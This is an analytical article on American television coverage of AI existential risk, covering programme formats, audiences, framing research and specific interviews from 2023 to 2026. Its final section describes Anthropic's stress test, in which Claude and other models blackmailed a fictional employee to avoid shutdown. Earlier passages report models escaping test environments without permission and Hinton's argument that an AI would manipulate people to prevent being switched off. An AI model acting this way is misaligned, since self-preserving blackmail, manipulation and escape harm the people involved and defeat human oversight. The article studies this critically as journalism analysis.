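# Television interviews on AI risk: 60 Minutes, CNBC and broadcast coverage

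## The programmes, their formats and how framing works

In television interviews on AI risk, people who build or study artificial intelligence tell a general audience how dangerous the technology may become. American news programmes began to air these interviews regularly in 2023, within months of the release of the chatbot ChatGPT. Some of the guests run AI companies. Sundar Pichai heads Google, Demis Hassabis heads its research arm, Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Others, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are scientists whose earlier research made today's systems possible. Jacob Coxon was little known until September 2026. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic when he resigned with a public warning and gave a series of interviews.

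Most of these people appeared on CBS, and the best known of the broadcasts aired on *60 Minutes*, the network's Sunday-evening newsmagazine. The programme began in 1968, and Fortune (2023) listed it as the most-watched prime-time news programme.

### Four formats

The same guest can come across quite differently depending on who booked the interview, how much an editor cut and whether anyone else got to speak.

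*60 Minutes* consists of self-contained segments of about 13 minutes or more, which a correspondent narrates. Hinton's ran for 13 minutes, according to CBS's *AI “might take over” one day if it isn’t developed responsibly* (2023). Producers and correspondents pick the subject and approach the guest. A company chief also has some say, since a crew can film inside an office only with the company's permission. The programme then cuts the interview, and the longer versions it sometimes releases show how much it removes. Media Confidential's *TV Ratings* (2025) noted a 73-minute cut on YouTube of the November 2025 interview with President Trump, longer than the programme's full hour with advertisements.

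A segment does not have to include a second guest. CBS News' *About Us* describes a mixture of investigations, newsmaker interviews, features and profiles, and a profile does not need critics the way an investigation does. Every segment has narration, which the correspondent records after the interview and can use to add context or doubts that the guest did not have to answer during it.

Different people ran *60 Minutes* when it aired its AI segments in 2023 and in autumn 2026. Barrett Media reports that Bill Owens, the executive producer, left because of clashes with management and ownership over editorial control, and that Tanya Simon replaced him. A larger overhaul followed in 2026 under David Ellison, chief executive of the parent company Paramount, and Bari Weiss, whom Ellison had hired as editor-in-chief of CBS News. Porter (2026), who openly disapproves of the overhaul, reports in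 *Weekly on-air ratings, Sept. 7-13* that several correspondents and producers lost their jobs and that another executive producer took over.

The business channels CNBC and Bloomberg Television mostly interview executives live. Their bookers look for guests who can discuss the day's market news, and company press offices are usually glad to offer a chief executive around a product launch or a set of results. The interviews air unedited, although the channels post selected clips afterwards. The drawback is that the presenter has to challenge a doubtful statement on the spot or let it go. A second speaker, if there is one, is usually another presenter or a market analyst, and less often a scientist who might dispute the guest's account of the risk.

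Cable news channels such as CNN and Fox News book guests to discuss the story of the day, and a well-known host interviews them live or with light editing. Panels are common, though real disagreement may be rarer than they suggest. *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018) cites a 2005 finding by the Project for Excellence in Journalism that 52% of stories about controversial issues on CNN, MSNBC and Fox News offered only one viewpoint. That figure is old. A newer and far larger study, by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, covers 13.4 million television news segments from December 2012 to October 2022. Moser (2025) reports that the broadcast networks (ABC, CBS and NBC) continued to cover similar topics in similar language, while the cable channels moved further away from them. The broadcast networks also gave a larger share of their segments to technology.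 The data end just before ChatGPT appeared, so they show each channel's earlier habits but not how it covered AI afterwards.

Morning shows and public television favour conversations of several minutes, live or taped, with guests whom producers pick because of a current story. Hinton's first CBS interview was of this sort. On 25 March 2023, while Hinton was still working with Google, Brook Silva-Braga talked with him about the past, present and future of AI. CBS (2023) introduced the item by saying that chatbots were bringing his work to widespread attention. Broadcasters often publish leftover material online. CBS News' *Web exclusive* has extra footage of Hinton showing Silva-Braga how he uses AI models, and an extended interview accompanies CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026).

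These programmes seldom put a second guest in the same studio. The *PBS News Hour*, on public television, interviewed two guests on separate evenings. In *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), which aired on 9 September, Geoff Bennett questioned Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter, for seven minutes about Coxon's accusations. Coxon appeared eight days later, in PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026).

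### The main broadcasts and their audiences

| Date | Programme | Interviewer and guest |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2023 | CBS morning news | Brook Silva-Braga with Geoffrey Hinton |
| 16 April 2023 | *60 Minutes* | Scott Pelley with Sundar Pichai |
| 8 October 2023 (repeat June 2024) | *60 Minutes* | Scott Pelley with Geoffrey Hinton |
| April 2025 | *60 Minutes* | Scott Pelley with Demis Hassabis |
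| November 2025 | *60 Minutes* | Anderson Cooper with Dario Amodei |
| About 9 September 2026 | CNN | Anderson Cooper with Jacob Coxon |
| 10 September 2026 | Fox News podcast | Bret Baier with Jacob Coxon |
| About 10 September 2026 | CBS News | Interview with Jacob Coxon |
| 17 September 2026 | *PBS News Hour* | Geoff Bennett with Jacob Coxon |
| 27 September 2026 | *CBS Sunday Morning* | Segment on AI |
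| 4 October 2026 | *60 Minutes* | Edition centred on AI, with a report on work |
| November 2026 | CBS | Interview with Yoshua Bengio |

The season average is a reasonable guide to how many people watched the *60 Minutes* segments of 2025. In the 2024–25 season, when Hassabis appeared, the programme averaged 8.32 million viewers over 27 broadcasts, according to ratings from Nielsen, which measures American television audiences (Lewis, 2025, *CBS News Flagship '60 Minutes' Closes 2024-2025 Season*). In 2025–26, Amodei's season, the average was 9.1 million, according to CBS.

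Audiences for single editions vary widely, and football explains much of the variation. The edition of 4 October 2026 drew 10.2 million viewers, the most since March. Seitz (2026), in *'60 Minutes' Rebounds With More Than 10 Million Viewers*, partly credits the National Football League game that aired immediately before it. Katz (2026), in *‘60 Minutes’ Draws Smallest 4th-Episode Audience in 25 Years*, reports that the audience was 6.06 million a week later, when no national game preceded the programme. The season's first edition, on 13 September, had drawn 7.94 million. The October peak therefore does not show that viewers came for AI. The Trump interview, whose 14 million viewers were the programme's largest audience since 2021, also followed a football game.

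These numbers are averages for the hour. On 11 October the audience grew by 15% over the course of the programme, so a segment's reach depends on where in the hour it ran. Clips also reach viewers who aren't counted in the ratings. CBS counts more than 2.5 billion social media views of *60 Minutes* videos during the 2025–26 season, across all subjects.

### Existential risk and its neighbours

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. In these broadcasts, the possible cause is AI. The usual account starts with superintelligence, which is AI more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. It then moves to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system.

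By September 2026, news reports on AI risk were mostly about extinction, and they included estimates of its probability. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) mentions estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more for an AI catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend), put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. These numbers are personal judgements, because there are no past cases from which to calculate them.

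The same segments also cover misuse, job loss and bias. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, for instance by attacking a power grid. Job loss can happen even when nobody intends harm and the AI works exactly as its makers hoped. Bias means that a system treats some groups unfairly, for instance when it screens job applicants or decides on loans. All three can ruin lives, but humanity would normally survive and remain in charge, so it could still put things right.

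Misuse and existential risk overlap. WZMQ 19 reported that Coxon told Anderson Cooper that future AIs with "independent volition" could build "extinction-level bioweapons". If a terrorist built the same weapon with an AI's help, that would be misuse, and it might also kill everyone. Preventing this kind of misuse requires policing and restricting access to dangerous knowledge, whereas preventing an AI from acting on its own requires alignment research, or not building it yet.

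Television coverage rarely separates the different risks of AI. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei names economic impacts and misuse one after the other as things his company is thinking about. The items listed beside CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* include one on AI as a tool for making biological weapons and another on a superintelligence that could kill off humanity. A viewer who is "worried about AI" after watching may be worried about any of these, and a guest who plays down one risk has not necessarily said anything about the rest.

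### Framing

Framing means choosing which aspects of a subject to stress, which shapes what kind of problem it appears to be. Every report has to do this, because a 13-minute segment can't cover everything. In 2015 the physicist Max Tegmark was a guest on a CBS morning segment about the future of AI. In *CBS takes on AI*, Tegmark (2015) praised the segment for avoiding the tired "robots-will-turn-evil" message and for reporting on a robotics contest. Eleven years later, the headline on CBS's Coxon interview was about AI smart enough to kill us. The technology had changed enormously in between, so framing explains only part of the contrast.

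Lucy Obozintsev's 2018 master's thesis at the University of Delaware, completed more than four years before ChatGPT's release, is an early attempt to measure how news organisations framed AI and whether the framing mattered. Obozintsev used eight frames that the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet had drawn up for science news. The two most relevant here are "social progress", which presents a technology as a way to solve problems and improve life, and "Pandora's box", which presents it as something that may run out of control, with no way back.

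For the first half of the study, Obozintsev searched a news database for items from 2007 to 2017 with "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening. The search returned 632 items, and Obozintsev sampled a random tenth from each outlet: 37 from The New York Times, 13 from The Washington Post, 8 from USA Today and 6 from CNN. Obozintsev also meant to include Fox News and MSNBC, but the database had nothing from either. One item could have several frames.

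Social progress was the most common frame, appearing in 43 of the 64 items (67%, which the thesis misprints as 57%). The Pandora's box frame appeared in 21 items, 20 treated AI as a contest between companies or countries, and 15 focused on economic benefits and competition. Only 5 raised public accountability, meaning whose interests the research serves and who answers for it.

Obozintsev found no significant difference between the outlets and concluded that they covered AI more or less uniformly. But with only six items from CNN, a test was very unlikely to detect one. The count for the Pandora's box frame is also doubtful, because a second coder's agreement with Obozintsev on that frame may have been mostly due to chance. The study still supports the broad finding that the press was mostly positive about AI in those years, but it is very weak evidence about television.

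In the second half, in March 2018, Obozintsev tested the two leading frames on 176 students in communication courses, who took part for extra credit. Each read one of four versions of a New York Times article about software that recognises emotions. One version stressed benefits such as better medical treatment, one stressed dangers, one contained both sets of passages and one had neither. The students then said how hopeful, enthusiastic, worried and afraid they felt, how safe they thought AI was, whether it would do society more harm than good, and how far they agreed with seven statements about AI.

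Neither frame alone had a significant effect on any of the answers. People who read about the dangers were no more worried or afraid than the others, and no more inclined to think that AI threatened humanity's existence. Only the two frames together had a significant effect, raising positive feelings, measured as the average of hope and enthusiasm (p = .03, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 3% of the time). Obozintsev suggests that readers already had fears about AI, and trusted the good news more once the article had acknowledged them. That is plausible, but the study included more than thirty such tests, and with that many, one or two will usually come out significant by chance.

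The null results need just as much care. The "dangerous" version described insurers raising the fees of customers who seem depressed and employers reprimanding bored staff, which are much milder harms than extinction. Nobody checked that the students had read the article. It was also one short text, whereas television offers a face, a voice and a good deal of repetition. The most informative answers may be those to an open question about what came to mind on hearing of AI. Most students wrote about a threat to humanity, often involving robots, whichever version they had read. If American undergraduates already thought this way in 2018, then the executives and scientists who appeared on television from 2023 were telling people that a danger they already knew from the cinema might be real.

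Opinions differ on how television handled AI risk. Some think it gave the public fair warning by letting people who knew the technology say early and plainly how badly it could go. Others think it gave the companies airtime and credibility by repeating their claims without testing them. A third view is that it made AI risk a story about markets and politics, in which share prices, jobs and elections crowded out the question of whether the danger is real.

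## The view that television gave the public a fair warning

Hinton helped to invent the methods behind today's AI, and Coxon helped to train some of OpenAI's most advanced models. Both came to think that AI could escape human control. People who hold this view argue that the public deserves to hear such a warning directly from people in their position, even if it turns out to be wrong. A forecaster who gives a hurricane a 10% chance of hitting a town has given a useful warning even if the storm misses. But a fair warning requires speakers who are sincere and know the subject, and a programme that tells viewers how unsure the speakers are and whether other experts disagree.

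The sincerity of these warnings is easier to check than their accuracy. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. Both departures count against the charge that such warnings are marketing, though they don't show that either man is right.

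### Hinton on *60 Minutes*

Scott Pelley's 2023 interview with Hinton is the best test of this view because it reached a large audience early and CBS published the text. CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023) is a transcript of the version that aired again in 2024. In the first nine minutes, the subtitles of the original, 60 Minutes' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton*, differ from this transcript only in small details such as Hinton's age.

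Pelley opens by asking whether humanity knows what it is doing, and Hinton answers "No". In reply to a series of short questions, Hinton says that AI systems understand, are intelligent and have experiences in the same sense as people do. He thinks they probably aren't conscious yet, because they don't have much self-awareness, but that in time they will be. Scientists and philosophers dispute all of these claims, and the two men get through them in under a minute. The warning doesn't depend on consciousness, because a machine that feels nothing could still act against people's wishes.

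The programme then shows small robots playing soccer at Google's laboratory in London, a project Hinton had no part in. Engineers told the robots to score and left them to find out how, instead of programming them to play. Pelley explains that a neural network consists of layers of software, each of which handles part of the problem. When a robot scores, a signal travels back through the layers and strengthens the connections that led to the goal. When it fails, the connections responsible get weaker. The network improves over many attempts.

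The most important step in Hinton's argument is his claim that nobody understands exactly how these systems work. When Pelley objects that the technology was designed by people, Hinton replies, "No, it wasn't." He says people designed only the learning algorithm, which he compares to designing the principle of evolution, and the algorithm then produces a network that is good at its task. So engineers cannot simply look up what such a system is aiming at, or correct it line by line as they would an ordinary program.

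Loss of control comes up a little over five minutes in. Pelley asks about systems that write and run their own computer code, and Hinton says one way they might escape control is by modifying themselves like this. Pelley then objects, as most viewers probably would have, that people could just turn a malevolent system off. Hinton answers that it would talk them out of it, having learned manipulation from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. That is a reasonable answer about a system far more persuasive than any human, but it assumes that the system can reach the people who could turn it off and that they will listen.

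After a passage about Hinton's family and a demonstration of Google's chatbot Bard, which leaves Pelley speechless, Hinton turns to the complaint that chatbots only predict the next word. He agrees that they do, but says that predicting it really accurately takes understanding. To show this, he types a riddle into GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The rooms of a house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years. GPT-4's answer is to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones. It adds that painting the yellow rooms would waste resources and that the colour might end up slightly off, which Hinton had not thought of. The answer was good for 2023, but one puzzle that Hinton chose himself can't settle whether a chatbot understands anything.

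Hinton says AI will do the most good in health care, because it can already read medical images about as well as radiologists and is designing drugs. Asked for the risks, he begins with a class of people who are unemployed and "not valued much". Pelley's narration adds fake news, bias in hiring and policing, and battlefield robots. Pelley asks for a path to safety only after this. Hinton says he can't see one that guarantees it. He adds that people usually get new things wrong the first time but must not do so with AI systems, because "they might take over".

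Pelley asks why they would want to. Hinton says only that it may happen, and that it isn't clear anyone can stop them from ever wanting to. Researchers usually explain that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it reach that goal. Viewers did not hear this explanation, only that a credible man took the possibility seriously.

About 260 of the transcript's roughly 1,870 words, or 14%, concern loss of control. That count includes the introduction's mention of machines taking over and the exchanges on self-modifying code, switching AI off and the path to safety. The explicit exchange about takeover is 55 words long, or 3% of the transcript. By comparison, about 170 words cover Hinton's ancestors, his father and his father's collection of papers on beetles. So CBS did not overwhelm its viewers with warnings of doom, although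 Pelley raised the possibility of a takeover at the start.

Hinton also hedged, giving no probability on the programme and closing by saying "we just don't know". CBS News' companion article, *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*, includes an even milder line that is not in the repeat, where Hinton recommends "quite a lot of awe" and "a little tiny bit of dread".

The segment covered disagreement much less well. Only Hinton and Pelley speak in the transcript, so Hinton states the sceptics' case about next-word prediction and calls it "crazy". The programme showed a picture of Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Pelley could have told viewers in one sentence that the three disagreed, but he did not mention that LeCun had publicly dismissed the fear of an AI takeover a few months earlier.

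Pelley also did not ask about Hinton's record as a forecaster. In 2016 Hinton had said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Seven years later, on *60 Minutes*, he described AI as only comparable to radiologists.

Hinton's new forecast was that in five years, by October 2028, AI "may well be able to reason better than us". By late 2026 this had largely come true for problems whose answers people or programs can check. In November, as Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of computation that researchers had been trying to prove since the late 1970s. AI still does worse on open-ended work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good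 as a recent human one they had not seen, and the better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Hinton's forecast about reasoning was, if anything, cautious. That makes his larger warning harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show whether such a system would try to take over.

### Coxon and the autumn of 2026

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, after giving the story to The Wall Street Journal. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". Two days later, Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, counted more than 150 million views of the announcement. Lichtenberg gives much lower figures for earlier warnings: 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about a million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026.

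Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* points out that Coxon revealed no secret, and Coxon himself attributed the reaction to timing. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, within about a week of each other that summer, that some of their models had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some of their evaluations. Hinton's talk of systems that "escape control" had been hypothetical in 2023, but now there were small examples. These incidents are evidence that a model can cross limits its makers believed were secure, but much weaker evidence that a model could keep people from regaining control, or would try to.

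Coxon's huge audience is no reason to trust him more than Leike or Sharma. Lichtenberg draws on the idea of an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Cascades spread false warnings as readily as true ones.

Coxon was more careful on CNN than in his post. He told Anderson Cooper that AI is not yet a threat to civilisation, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, which cites a TMZ report. He worries about how fast the systems are improving. He was less careful with CBS News, whose *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI development "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'". Viewers will have understood the comparison at once, but it can't have helped them distinguish what has already happened from what he fears.

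The most useful criticism of the CNN interview came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defends Coxon against people who had called him an entry-level employee or a Democratic operative. He accepts that someone with about three years inside the two companies can testify to what people there think, but he doesn't think this experience gives them special expertise in forecasting the fate of humanity. He complains that the media rarely distinguish between such testimony and forecasts.

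Marcus also says he has never seen a convincing explanation of how a superintelligent machine with a motive would go on to kill every human being. Coxon named bioweapons as a means on CNN, but naming a weapon does not explain how it would kill everyone. This is a serious gap in what viewers heard, though smaller than it looks, because people could permanently lose control of their future without all dying, and Marcus's objection does not apply to that possibility.

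The *PBS News Hour* had discussed the resignation the evening before Marcus wrote. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal gave Geoff Bennett a clearer account of the danger than Hinton had given Pelley. In his account, the danger begins with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train their own successors and so become more capable at increasing speed. Some of these systems might learn to reject human commands. Once they can direct drones or robots, they might decide that they don't need humans to achieve their objectives. Ramkumar stressed that the people who worry about this think it is possible but not necessarily likely.

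Ramkumar made one important slip, presenting a scientist's personal estimate as something closer to his company's opinion. He told viewers that a top Anthropic scientist had said "we think" there is a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. In the post that Marcus reproduces, Evan Hubinger writes "we" about the belief that AI could kill everyone, but "I personally think" about the number.

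On PBS News Hour, Bennett raised the suspicion that AI companies warn about AI out of self-interest. Ramkumar attributed that suspicion to David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, and then pointed out that Coxon had left the industry. Bennett also said that heavy regulation could stifle innovation and help China. Viewers heard secondhand doubts about the companies' motives and about regulation, but nobody argued that the danger itself is unlikely.

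David Pogue's report for *CBS Sunday Morning* on 27 September went further. According to the summary in CBS News' *AI risks* (2026), Pogue talked with Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner about the risks of AI that teaches itself to become smarter. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Turner has studied why AI systems might seek power. Pogue then asked Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI programme, whether the declarations of a threat to humanity should be taken seriously. Ng has long been a sceptic. In 2015 he compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

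One sceptic to three worried people may be too few or too many, depending on how opinion in the field divides. It is still an improvement on 2023, because the sceptic, whose record is as strong as most of the others', could answer in his own words. The opening of CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026) is less even-handed. It says that AI going rogue had left "the realm of science fiction" that summer, which is true of the break-outs but not of AI killing everyone, the subject of the headline.

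At least one sceptic got an interview to himself. In June, more than two months before Coxon resigned, the computer scientist Cal Newport told Hari Sreenivasan in Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026) that the AI industry's warnings of catastrophe are misleading. A viewer could therefore have heard both sides by following the subject for months, but not from the Hinton segment alone.

Forlini has a different complaint, that Coxon never says what people are supposed to do. Coxon did raise the possibility of a temporary ban on more capable models if companies and governments can't agree to slow down, as *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026) reports on Megyn Kelly's website, and Ramkumar explained on PBS that he wants the United States and China to coordinate. Hinton, too, had called for safety experiments, regulation and a treaty against military robots, although Pelley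 covered all three in one sentence of narration. But these are tasks for governments and laboratories, so Forlini is right that an ordinary viewer came away alarmed and with very little to do.

### Present harms

Marcus believes that AI is already doing harm and that a constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse. Many critics of the coverage also worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from bias, fraud and lost jobs. It could take up limited airtime or make these everyday harms seem trivial.

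The Hinton segment gives the critics some support. Hinton's answer about jobs and Pelley's sentence about fake news, bias and battlefield robots total about 50 words, compared with 260 on loss of control. But all of this took up only a sixth of the transcript, so Pelley could have made room for more on biased hiring software by cutting other material, such as the part about beetles.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. They published the results in PNAS in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing their hypotheses after seeing the results.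 Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. They then said how concerned they were about various risks.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which worried participants much more than extinction did throughout. The study had about sixty times as many participants as Obozintsev's student experiment, so it was far more likely to detect a drop in concern if there had been one.

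This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry, but it doesn't answer the critics' whole complaint. Participants read a few headlines rather than watching months of television, and the experiments measured what they said shortly afterwards. The experiments also didn't test effects on editors or legislators, whose time is limited. A Senate hearing on superintelligence takes a morning that could have gone to bias in hiring. Critics would do better to look for the effect in how editors and legislators spend their time, since viewers seem able to worry about both.

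### Who pays for the reporting

CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), an article with video published on 24 November, introduces Bengio as the most cited scientist alive, who now worries that society isn't ready for what is coming. The author, Shaun Raviv, is a Tarbell Fellow. According to his biography beside the article, he is funded through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that supports news coverage of AI.

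The Tarbell Center's donors have included Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving that also spends heavily on preventing AI catastrophes. Critics such as Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argue that the same circle of donors pays for the research, the advocacy and some of the journalism about extinction. Marcus thinks the people he calls "Doomers" have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars in all. The Center says that newsrooms keep full editorial control and that donors have no input on the stories.

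That answers the accusation that donors dictate what reporters write, but not a subtler one. A donor who pays for reporters on one subject will get more stories about it, even if every reporter is independent.

The tone of the Bengio article, at least, needs no such explanation. CBS's own staff wrote about Coxon in September under equally alarming headlines, including the one about AI "smart enough to kill us" and CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026). None of those four journalists' biographies mentions outside funding. The fellowship may have changed whether CBS had a reporter free to write about Bengio at all. The network was open about the arrangement, but the biography could have included a sentence on where the Center gets its money, so that readers didn't have to look it up.

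## The view that television passed on what the companies said

People who hold this view think television let AI companies describe their own technology to a mass audience and seldom checked the description. They point to two incentives. A broadcaster needs a company's permission to film inside its laboratory, which gives it a reason to report favorably. A company benefits when its technology seems mysteriously powerful, even if that frightens the public, because a system that might threaten humanity also sounds as if it could easily handle ordinary business tasks such as accounting.

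Nobody has produced evidence of an explicit bargain between CBS and an AI company, but the argument doesn't depend on one. If a company decides which rooms, employees and demonstrations a crew can film, the report will tend to be about what the company does well.

### The Pichai segment

Scott Pelley's report on Google, which aired on 16 April 2023, is the clearest example. In the transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023), Pelley interviews Sundar Pichai, Demis Hassabis and four other named Google executives. Nobody from outside Google speaks. Near the end, a single sentence of narration mentions unnamed critics who say the rush to AI is coming too fast. Pelley also says that a few employees had quit, some because Google was moving too slowly and others because it was moving too fast, which makes its pace sound about right. He then places Google "somewhere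 in the optimistic middle" between people who hope AI will save humanity and people who predict doom, a description that a critic would probably have disputed.

Google had a lot to gain from making a good impression. Microsoft had linked its search engine to a chatbot that February, and Google had just released its own chatbot, Bard. Viewers saw Pelley exclaim "Holy Cow!" at a story Bard wrote from a six-word prompt, and they learned that Google's new campus collects more water than it uses. The robot soccer match and the Bard demonstration appeared again in the Hinton segment six months later.

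Even when Pichai described Google's caution, he was also boasting about its technology. He told Pelley that Google was being responsible by holding back advanced versions of Bard, which he said could reason and plan, but viewers had only his word for this.

Pelley did check some of what Google showed him. James Manyika, a senior vice president, asked Bard about inflation, and it wrote an essay and recommended five books. CBS looked for the books days later and found that Bard had invented all five. AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) names one of them, *The Inflation Wars: A Modern History*, which Bard attributed to Peter Temin, a real economist at MIT. Pichai admitted on air that nobody in the field had solved the problem of chatbots making things up.

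Pelley was also tough in the "black box" exchange. After Pichai said that engineers can't quite tell why a system gives a particular answer, Pelley asked how Google could have "turned it loose on society" without fully understanding it. Pichai replied that nobody fully understands the human mind either. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called this a "rhetorical sleight of hand", because companies don't release human minds as products. Bender is right, but viewers heard Pichai's answer only because Pelley asked a good question. Pichai also introduced a prime-time audience to the word "alignment", which he described as developing AI that fits human values, and said this was not for a company to decide.

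*60 Minutes* could have interviewed critics as well as company executives. Six weeks earlier, Lesley Stahl had interviewed Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about the company's new chatbot, and her report also included interviews with Gary Marcus and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru.

### What Google's model knew of Bengali

The segment's worst error concerned emergent properties, which are abilities a large AI model develops without specific training for them. Pelley said one Google program had adapted on its own after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". Manyika then said that with very little prompting in Bengali, "it can now translate all of Bengali", and that Google was aiming for a thousand languages.

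CBS didn't name the program. BuzzFeed News identified it as PaLM, the model behind Bard, and reported the objections of Margaret Mitchell, who had once co-led Google's AI ethics team. Mitchell pointed to a paper by Google's own researchers, which reports that Bengali made up 0.026% of PaLM's training data. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes, so even that small share comes to about 200 million tokens, or as much text as hundreds of novels. Mitchell explained that a model trained on some Bengali will easily produce more of it when prompted in Bengali, and that no AI can speak a language well if it has never had access to it. The paper had been public for a year, so CBS could have checked the claim.

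Bender objected to Manyika's words as well as Pelley's. She asked what "all of Bengali" even meant and how Google had tested it.

Jason Post, a Google spokesperson, replied that the company had never claimed PaLM had no training in Bengali. He said Google had trained it to complete sentences in many languages, including English and Bengali, but not to translate between them or answer questions, and that PaLM had learned to do those things by itself. Pichai had made much the same claim on stage in 2022, when he said PaLM had never been trained on the same sentence in both English and Bengali.

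It is false that PaLM had never seen Bengali, but fair to say that Google did not specifically train it to translate Bengali. Pichai's statement about parallel sentences is more doubtful. In May 2023 three Google researchers, Eleftheria Briakou, Colin Cherry and George Foster, reported that PaLM's training text had accidentally included more than 30 million translation pairs across at least 44 languages. These quite possibly included some translations from Bengali.

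The difference matters for judging how dangerous AI is. If a model could learn a language without seeing any text in it, its makers would have no idea what it might learn next. Learning to translate between two languages from huge amounts of text in both is far less mysterious, though it still shows that developers can't predict everything a system will be able to do from what they meant to teach it. Pelley could have made that point by telling the story accurately.

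CBS bears most of the blame, because the false sentence is in Pelley's narration and Manyika may not have heard it before the broadcast. CBS did not comment on the record to BuzzFeed News. According to a note under the transcript, CBS edited the text to match the video, and the sentence about Bengali is still there. But Google benefited from the error. Mitchell said belief in "magic" properties "serves Google's PR goals", and Bender argued that such talk makes regulation harder because it shifts responsibility from the company to the system.

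### Hassabis in 2025

Pelley returned to Google DeepMind in April 2025 for a segment on Hassabis. According to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, they discussed the dangers of people using AI for harm and of losing control of systems as they become more autonomous. They also discussed whether competition would push safety aside, which Hassabis called one of his big worries (VentureBeat, 2025). He wanted the leading companies and countries to coordinate, and thought developers could teach an AI values much as parents teach a child.

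Hassabis was franker about loss of control than Pichai had been two years earlier, and his warning that AI companies may neglect safety was unflattering to the industry. But he was talking about companies in general. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published the safety documentation only weeks later. Fortune (2025) soon listed Google and OpenAI among the companies that had delayed such disclosures. CBS's written account contains no question about Google's delay, although asking would have been a good way to find out how competition was affecting the company.

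### Anthropic's blackmail test

CBS News' *Anthropic* advertised Anderson Cooper's November 2025 report as a visit to a "well-guarded San Francisco headquarters". Only Dario Amodei and three of his employees speak in the written version that CBS News published.

The most memorable part is an experiment in which Anthropic made Claude an assistant at a fictional company and gave it control of an email account. Claude learned from the emails that someone was about to shut it down, and that Kyle, the only employee who could prevent this, was having an affair. Claude wrote to Kyle, threatening to send the evidence to the entire board unless he cancelled the shutdown within five minutes.

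Anthropic had published a study of this kind of test five months earlier. CBS gave the main caveat, calling the experiment an extreme stress test that left Claude few options. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the researchers as saying, more bluntly, that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that a model in ordinary use would usually have better alternatives. VentureBeat reported that they had also seen no such behaviour outside experiments. CBS's written version includes neither of these last two points.

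CBS also reported that almost all the popular models from other companies had resorted to blackmail. That is a fair summary of the study, which covered 16 models, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's own model did at least as badly as four of the others. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a further experiment, explicit instructions not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage cut the rate from 96% to 37%. That is a large improvement, but 37% is still alarming when the instructions directly prohibited the behavior.

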